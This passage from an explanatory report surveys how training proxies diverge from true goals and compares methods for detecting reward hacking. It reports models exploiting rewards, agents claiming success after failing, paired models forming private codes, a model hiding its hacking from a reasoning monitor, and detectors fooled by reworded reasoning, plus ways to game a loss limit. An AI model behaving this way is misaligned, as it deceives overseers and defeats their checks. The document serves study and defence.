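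Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls the proposal a valuable contribution and loss an excellent research tool, and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Developers can change it by altering how they train or test a model. And a limit on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan therefore wants several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

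oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from Kaplan's reply. The capability index is Anthropic's own.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The models o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, and this training taught them to reason at length before answering. They scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's index gives similar values for the reasoning models, 142.67 for o1 and 147.06 for o3.

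Equal loss did not mean equal capability for these past models, but the figures don't show that loss is unimportant. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and an index score 10 points higher. GPT-4.5 scored lower than o3 because their later training differed. Epoch AI explains that extending this training to a larger model takes a lot of time, computing power and data, and that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Loss may therefore be a reasonable guide to what pretraining contributes, though it doesn't measure the effect of later training.

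*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki's own list of difficulties includes progress outside pretraining, the problem of comparing companies, the lack of a link to practical tests, and uncertainty about how low loss can go. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree more about how central loss should be to a limit than about what loss measures.

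The capability index summarises benchmarks, which favour tasks with answers that a computer can check. Reinforcement learning also works best on these tasks, so part of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 may not carry over to other work.

Comparisons of loss per token can also mislead, because the result depends on how the text is split into tokens. A total loss of 1,000 nats on a file is 1.0 per token if the file is split into 1,000 tokens, but 0.91 if it is split into 1,100. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it splits text when it introduced GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Companies also test on different code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their loss curves but not the levels.

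### Would developers game the limit?

The figures for past models come from a time when there was no limit on loss and nobody had a reason to keep the measured loss high. Any claim about whether developers would game a limit is a forecast of how they would behave under new incentives.

Developers could easily raise a model's measured loss. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never predicts the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. More subtly, developers could make a model with a true loss of 0.68 give 7.7% of its probability to tokens that never occur in the test text. This would raise its measured loss to 0.76, and they could recover the original model by discarding those tokens. An auditor with access to the model could catch this trick quite easily, but would find it harder to judge an unusual choice of training data that raised the loss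 and also had a legitimate purpose.

The forecast that developers would shift towards reinforcement learning has better support, because o1 and o3 show how much capability this training can add at a constant loss. Larsen and colleagues think later training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They also warn that developers could keep discovering better pretraining methods and save them until someone lifted or broke the limit.

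They still favour a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They expect people to notice blatant gaming and improve the rules, and they think a delay would be valuable even if faster progress followed. An incomplete limit could do harm if it replaced a better one, but limiting loss can still be useful even though loss doesn't capture all progress.

### What observation cannot settle

Known cases can't show how often proxies fail, because they leave out the failures nobody noticed. Users complained about GPT-4o when its flattery was blatant. Milder flattery might also have raised approval ratings but drawn few complaints. The health-risk software was already in wide use when outside researchers compared its scores with patients' illnesses, and they could do so only because they had access to the records.

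Observation rarely isolates a cause either. Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label while keeping the data the same, so their explanation is the most secure. OpenAI could run a similar test by training several versions of the April update, each without one of the changes. Even the health audit did not establish how much harm the software did, because nobody knows how the patients who missed out on extra help would have fared with it.

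Records of past models cannot settle whether developers would game a limit on loss. Better evidence would come from an experiment in which one team builds the most capable model it can while keeping the measured loss above a threshold, and independent auditors try to find out how the team did it.

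## Trials of methods for detecting the separation

Developers want to notice divergence in time to stop training or discard the model. The most direct way is to keep checking the model's outputs against a reference measure. Because this takes a lot of resources, researchers have also tried summary statistics, second judges, ensembles and trained detectors.

### Auditing successive checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. To audit one, developers have it answer a set of prompts, then score the answers with the reference measure, such as ratings from a panel of experts. They repeat this at later checkpoints and compare the trend in these scores with the trend in the proxy's scores. Each audit must use the checkpoint's own answers, because a proxy that was reliable on earlier answers may not be reliable on new ones.

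The number of answers determines what an audit can detect. Suppose the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 70% between two checkpoints, and experts check n answers from each. Then

standard error of the difference = √(0.8 × 0.2/n + 0.7 × 0.3/n)

With 100 answers per checkpoint, the standard error is 6.1 percentage points, so the fall is 1.6 standard errors. With 300, the standard error is 3.5 points and the fall is 2.8 standard errors. Developers who react only to differences of at least 1.96 standard errors would notice this fall about 38% of the time with 100 answers and 81% of the time with 300.

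Using the same prompts at both checkpoints can make the comparison more sensitive. If 15 of 100 prompts go from a correct answer to a wrong one and 5 go the other way, the fall is again 10 points. Only the 20 prompts that changed add noise, so the standard error is √20, or about 4.5 points, and the fall is about 2.2 standard errors.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) audited a Qwen3-8B model they trained on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length, so it was certain to go wrong.

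| Training step (of 476) | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

If we treat the three samples as independent, the fall was 0.8 standard errors by step 30 and 2.2 by step 45. The audit therefore gave a fairly clear warning in the first tenth of training, while the proxy was rising. Over the whole run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

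The audit did not reveal the cause. The share of replies with an answer in the required format fell from 90% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and replies were limited to 256 tokens, so long replies were cut off before they reached it. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers.

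An early audit can miss divergence that starts later. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model extra reward for a known shortcut, such as including praise for its own answer. In the six runs where the model learned to exploit the bonus, it started as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It learned to exploit shortcuts sooner when they already tended to occur in good answers.

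### Rolling correlation and regret gap

Sahoo and Shenk also calculated two statistics from about 15,000 answers logged during training. Their true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing one.

The *rolling correlation* is the correlation between proxy and true reward over the latest 128 answers. It should be close to 1 if the proxy is good and fall towards zero or below as the two separate. In this run it hovered around zero and ended at −0.02. Two unrelated quantities often have a correlation as far from zero as 0.17 in samples of this size, so its frequent dips below zero mean little. The low correlation showed that the proxy was poor, but it couldn't show when the harm began because it hadn't started high.

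The *regret gap* measures how far the proxy has risen beyond what the true reward justifies:

regret gap = proxy gain − α × true gain

Here α is a conversion rate between the two rewards, estimated from the first tenth of training. The gap rose unevenly, came close to 2 at times, and ended at 1.10. It correctly indicated that the proxy was improving without a matching improvement in the true reward. But the estimate of α assumes that the two rewards move together at first, and in this run accuracy fell from 50% to 33% in that first tenth.

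The chosen true reward also did not reflect most of the damage. Before training, about 50% of answers were right and 40% wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of 0.035. The average reward changed little despite the large fall in right answers, because a missing answer scores higher than a wrong one.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, used the rolling correlation as an alarm that goes off when the correlation over 50 time steps falls more than 0.5 below the level expected from early training. They tested it as one of six detectors on simulated games, robots and navigation tasks. Together, the six detectors caught 81.7% of the episodes that experts had labelled as hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. These figures don't measure how well the correlation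 alarm works by itself.

### Ties among the top scores

Scores that correlate reasonably well with the reference can still be poor at identifying the best output when many outputs share the highest scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference, but choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

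Much of the correlation came from prompts whose four answers were all good or all bad. Agreement about those prompts doesn't help to choose between the answers. Within a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four its top score, the choice is random and the expected true score is 0.74.

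Training can make ties more common by pushing most outputs towards the top of the scale. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect replies that merely looked like a lawyer's work. The score depended mostly on length, which the training reward also favoured. By the end of training it averaged 0.98 out of 1, and nearly every reply scored high whether or not it was correct.

Landesberg had GPT-5 choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. Ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Some pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the task easier.

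### Flipping single claims

Developers of natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can't tell from an overall reconstruction score which claims in an explanation contributed to it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto tests the claims one at a time:

1. An AI editor changes one specific claim and leaves the rest of the explanation alone.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the edited text.
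3. The auditor measures how far the reconstruction score falls, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Dingeto calls a claim *grounded* if the fall exceeds a threshold. The reconstruction depends on a grounded claim, but the claim may still be false.

The test covered 1,517 claims in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations had an average reconstruction score of 0.84. At a threshold of 0.02, 4.2% of the claims were grounded, compared with 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Changing almost any specific claim would therefore have had little effect on the score. The general meaning mattered far more, since paraphrased explanations kept 89% of the score and explanations with their content words masked kept only 4%.

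The estimate of about 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control experiment, reconstruction identified only 28% of the time a topic that the activation did contain. Many specific facts may also be missing from the activation, which would leave the verbaliser with nothing to base them on. Probes that read the activation directly were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic.

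The quality of the edits strongly affects the measured share of grounded claims. Only 68.4% of one AI editor's edits were valid. Most of its invalid edits also changed other parts of the explanation, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times larger. Dingeto used a different editor, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

### Private codes and a second reconstructor

Dingeto compared grounding with truth by training small language models on artificial stories with known facts. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. According to the explanation, she was at a market with a mirror, yet the reconstruction score was 0.94. Changing either "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstructor was using both false claims. The verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code, as in the earlier example where "Portugal" stood for Spain.

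Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's explanations. In the parts of the explanations where codes occurred, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't just because the new reconstructor was worse.

The swap exposes a code that only one pair of models shares. It would miss a code that the second reconstructor had also learned. It would also miss false claims that don't affect the reconstruction, which seem to be the more common problem in the released NLA.

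### Making the model easier to check

Dingeto's proposed remedy, *RECAP*, changes the model under study instead of the NLA. During training, linear classifiers predict chosen facts from the model's activations, and their errors are added to the model's loss. This trains the model to keep those facts in a form that simple probes can read. An auditor can later train a new probe and compare its readings with the NLA's claims.

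With RECAP, the artificial-story models showed no private codes, and their NLAs stated nearly all the chosen facts correctly. RECAP worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small language model with ordinary pretraining. For that model, the chosen facts were whether certain words appeared in the preceding text.

| | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the explanation that were in the text | 6% | 44% |
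| Probe's AUC for telling true claims from false ones | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| The same, against an adversary | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The adversary replaced a true word with the false word that gave the highest reconstruction score. This avoided about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word would have caused, so the score was almost useless for catching the lies. The probe still caught most of them because it reads the activation, which the adversary couldn't edit.

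For 64 chosen words, RECAP raised Pythia's prediction loss by 0.010 nats per token, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats. RECAP improved the probe only on the chosen words. Developers also have to keep using the classifiers during further training. Without them, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps, though using them at every tenth step preserved most of it. A probe can show that the model stores a fact, but not that the fact influences what the model does.

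### Disagreement between judges

Without a reference measure, developers can score each output with several reward models and treat disagreement as a warning. They can also train on the ensemble's average or lowest score. According to Afrin and Shihab's *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both found in 2023 that ensembles reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein's group also found that ensembles worked better if their members already differed before reward training, but that language models still exploited errors that every member shared. More recently, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) follows Coste and colleagues in optimising the worst-case reward over an ensemble.

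Afrin and Shihab's mathematics explains why shared errors survive. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus a shared error with variance S and an independent error of its own with variance U. With J judges,

variance of the average score's error = S + U/J

expected disagreement = U × (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for the same output. The shared error appears only in the first formula. The table compares two ensembles of four judges, in which every judge is equally accurate individually.

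| | S | U | Variance of the average score's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar judges | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Independent judges | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The independent judges disagree five times as much, but their average is far more accurate. An alarm based on disagreement would go off more often for the better ensemble.

Developers cannot use the judges' scores alone to distinguish an error that all the judges share from real quality. The same problem arises when a gold reward model shares the proxy's errors. Developers need outside information, just as the chi-squared bound requires an estimate of the proxy's correlation with the true reward.

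Shared errors do more damage as selection gets stricter. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance in the first formula. For K = 32, this limit is 2.4 for the similar judges and 1.3 for the independent ones.

Real judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Adding a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with judges that work more like classifiers. On criteria with graded scores, the two kinds agreed more with each other than with human labels. Passing the first judge's uncertain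 cases to a judge of the other kind gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

Ensembles still have some value. Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on 120 school maths problems, with 32 answers to each from a very small language model. Picking the answer with the highest average score from the five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The average single judge did 2.8 percentage points worse and overrated its chosen answers more. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average.

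A trusted reference would reveal errors that all the judges share, but random errors in the reference look exactly like shared ones. Two references with independent errors would solve this in theory. In practice, the two AI judges that Afrin and Shihab considered for this role gave scores that correlated at 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee on how far selection can go wrong, but it was too loose to be useful with 80 audited pairs of answers, and they estimate that an informative version would require about 100,000.

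### Trained detectors

A detector can look for signs of cheating in what the model did instead of comparing scores. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter model on records of AI agents carrying out computer tasks through typed commands. The records came from Terminal-Wrench, a benchmark whose creators had prompted agents to cheat. The table shows how well the detector did on 690 records of unfamiliar tasks.

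| What the detector read | AUC | Cheating caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 0.947 | 83.0% |
| Record without the agent's reasoning | 0.621 | 8.5% |
| The same, with a detector trained on such records | 0.763 | 22.8% |

On a subset of 442 records, the detector caught 90.6% of the cheating, and GPT-5.4, used as a judge, caught 71.3%. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the detector costs about one ten-thousandth as much per record.

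The detector depends heavily on agents describing what they are doing. When another model reworded the reasoning in 30 cheating records in neutral language, the detector missed seven of them. Small changes to the input can also shift its estimate greatly. Replacing one token in an artificial sequence raised the estimated probability of cheating from 0.3% to 87.7%.

The test data may also have made detection easier. Terminal-Wrench used a language model to rewrite the agents' messages in the cheating records, but not in the honest ones, to remove references to the instruction to cheat. The detector may therefore have succeeded partly by recognising the rewriter's style, much as the COVID-19 detectors recognised which collection an X-ray came from.

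Even the best-performing detector would raise many false alarms where cheating is rare. If 1% of runs involve cheating, and a detector catches 83% of those but also flags 5% of honest runs, only about 14% of its alarms will be correct.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested an AI agent that needs no labelled examples. It reads a training run's prompts, outputs and visible scores, compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, and searches for the step where the shortcut became common. The researchers could check its answer because they had added the shortcut's reward themselves. They dated the start of hacking to the step where both the extra reward and the shortcut's frequency in high-scoring outputs passed set thresholds.

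The best version of the agent found the hacking in all six runs and misdated its start by 20 steps on average. Most of this error came from one run in which the shortcut spread slowly, so its starting point was unclear. General-purpose coding agents also found all six cases but dated them less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, each missed three of the six. Every run contained hacking, so the comparison can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The comparison also tested how well the agent could date hacking afterwards, not how quickly the agent would have noticed it during training.

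### Rubrics based on real outcomes

An agent that reports success after failing can fool an AI judge. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by basing the judge's rubric on the known outcomes of past tasks, such as whether a customer's booking ended up correctly in the database. A language model judges these tasks with a general rubric, then revises the rubric based on the cases it misjudged. The researchers keep the version that does best on separate tasks and use it to judge new cases without checking their outcomes.

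One trial of the method used 62 customer-service tasks, 52 of which the agent had failed. The general rubric passed 9 of the failures, and the revised rubric passed 6. In one of the three failures that only the revised rubric caught, the agent told the customer that the booking was successful, although the booking system had rejected the payment.

The reduction in false passes from nine to six is encouraging but could easily be chance. The two rubrics disagreed on only three cases, and if they were equally good, the same rubric would be right on all three a quarter of the time. The difference in overall agreement was not significant (p = 0.248). Both rubrics also rejected eight of the ten successful attempts, and rejecting everything would have been more accurate than either. In a second test, on online shopping, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. Quinn and colleagues used a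 7-billion-parameter judge, so a stronger one might do better. They also did not train an agent against the revised rubric, so its resistance to optimisation is unknown.

### When to train on a detector

A detector is most informative if training has not rewarded the model for passing it. Once developers add the detector's score to the reward, the model can score better by improving or by changing just the features that the detector measures. Retraining a model until one version passes has a similar effect, because it also selects for faulty models that the detector misses.

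Dingeto saw this separation when training an NLA's verbaliser to make more grounded claims. The grounding score used as the reward rose, but results on the separate claim-flipping test did not improve. At the middle threshold, 2.1% of claims were grounded before training, and 2.5% or 2.0% afterwards, depending on the training method. The verbaliser had merged and rearranged sentences, which changed what the score counted. Dingeto also cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning led it to hide its reward hacking rather than stop it.

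Training on a detector can still be the better choice if it improves the model enough. For models that pass the test,

odds of being sound = odds before the test × (pass rate of sound models ÷ pass rate of faulty models)

Training on the detector usually makes the last ratio worse, but it may improve the odds before the test. The table gives three invented cases.

| | Sound before the test | Sound models that pass | Faulty models that pass | Sound among those that pass |
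|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector kept out of training | 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Detector used, large improvement | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Detector used, small improvement | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In the second case, the detector has become useless as a test, but developers still get a sound model more often than if they had kept the detector out of training. In the third case, they would have done better to keep it out.

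A lower pass rate also makes training more expensive. In the first case, 60% of models pass, so developers need 1.7 attempts on average. If only one in ten passed, they would need an average of ten, which few could afford for a large model. Because the attempts would share most of their data and methods, each failure would be evidence that the method tends to produce faulty models. Developers should therefore have less confidence in a model that finally passes.

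The main objection to training on a detector is that developers can't tell the second case from the third from the detector alone, because every model passes in both. They need a separate reference measure. In RECAP, for example, the classifiers' loss fell during training with 512 chosen words, but fresh probes could not read the words from the activations. Because most of the words were rare, the classifiers had reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent. Dingeto used the fresh probes to find the problem and fixed it by giving rare words more weight.

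Limited use of a reward may be safer than prolonged use, as it was with Bazzani and Mossing's reward for true claims. Developers can also test such rewards on small, disposable models first.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint audits | Trusted judgements of a few hundred new outputs per checkpoint | Falls in quality of about 10 percentage points | Rare failures, small falls and the cause |
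| Rolling correlation | A true score for every output in the window | Loss of agreement between proxy and true reward | When harm began, if agreement was always poor |
| Regret gap | True scores and an early period when the proxy works | Proxy gains without matching true gains | Harm that the chosen true reward barely penalises |
| Claim-flipping | A reconstructor and precise edits | Claims that don't affect reconstruction | Whether a claim is true |
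| Second reconstructor | Separate training on other explanations | Codes private to one pair of models | Codes that both reconstructors have learned |
| RECAP with a fresh probe | Changes to the model's own training | False claims about chosen content | False claims about anything else |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several judges | Errors that only some judges make | Errors that all judges share |
| Trained detector | Labelled examples of cheating | Cheating that the agent's reasoning reveals | Much of the cheating with hidden or reworded reasoning |
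| Agent that reads training logs | Outputs and scores from many training steps | Shortcuts that become common during training | Unknown, because the test was small and had no honest runs |
| Outcome-based rubric | Past tasks with known outcomes | Some failures that the agent reports as successes | Other false reports, and most real successes in the customer-service test |
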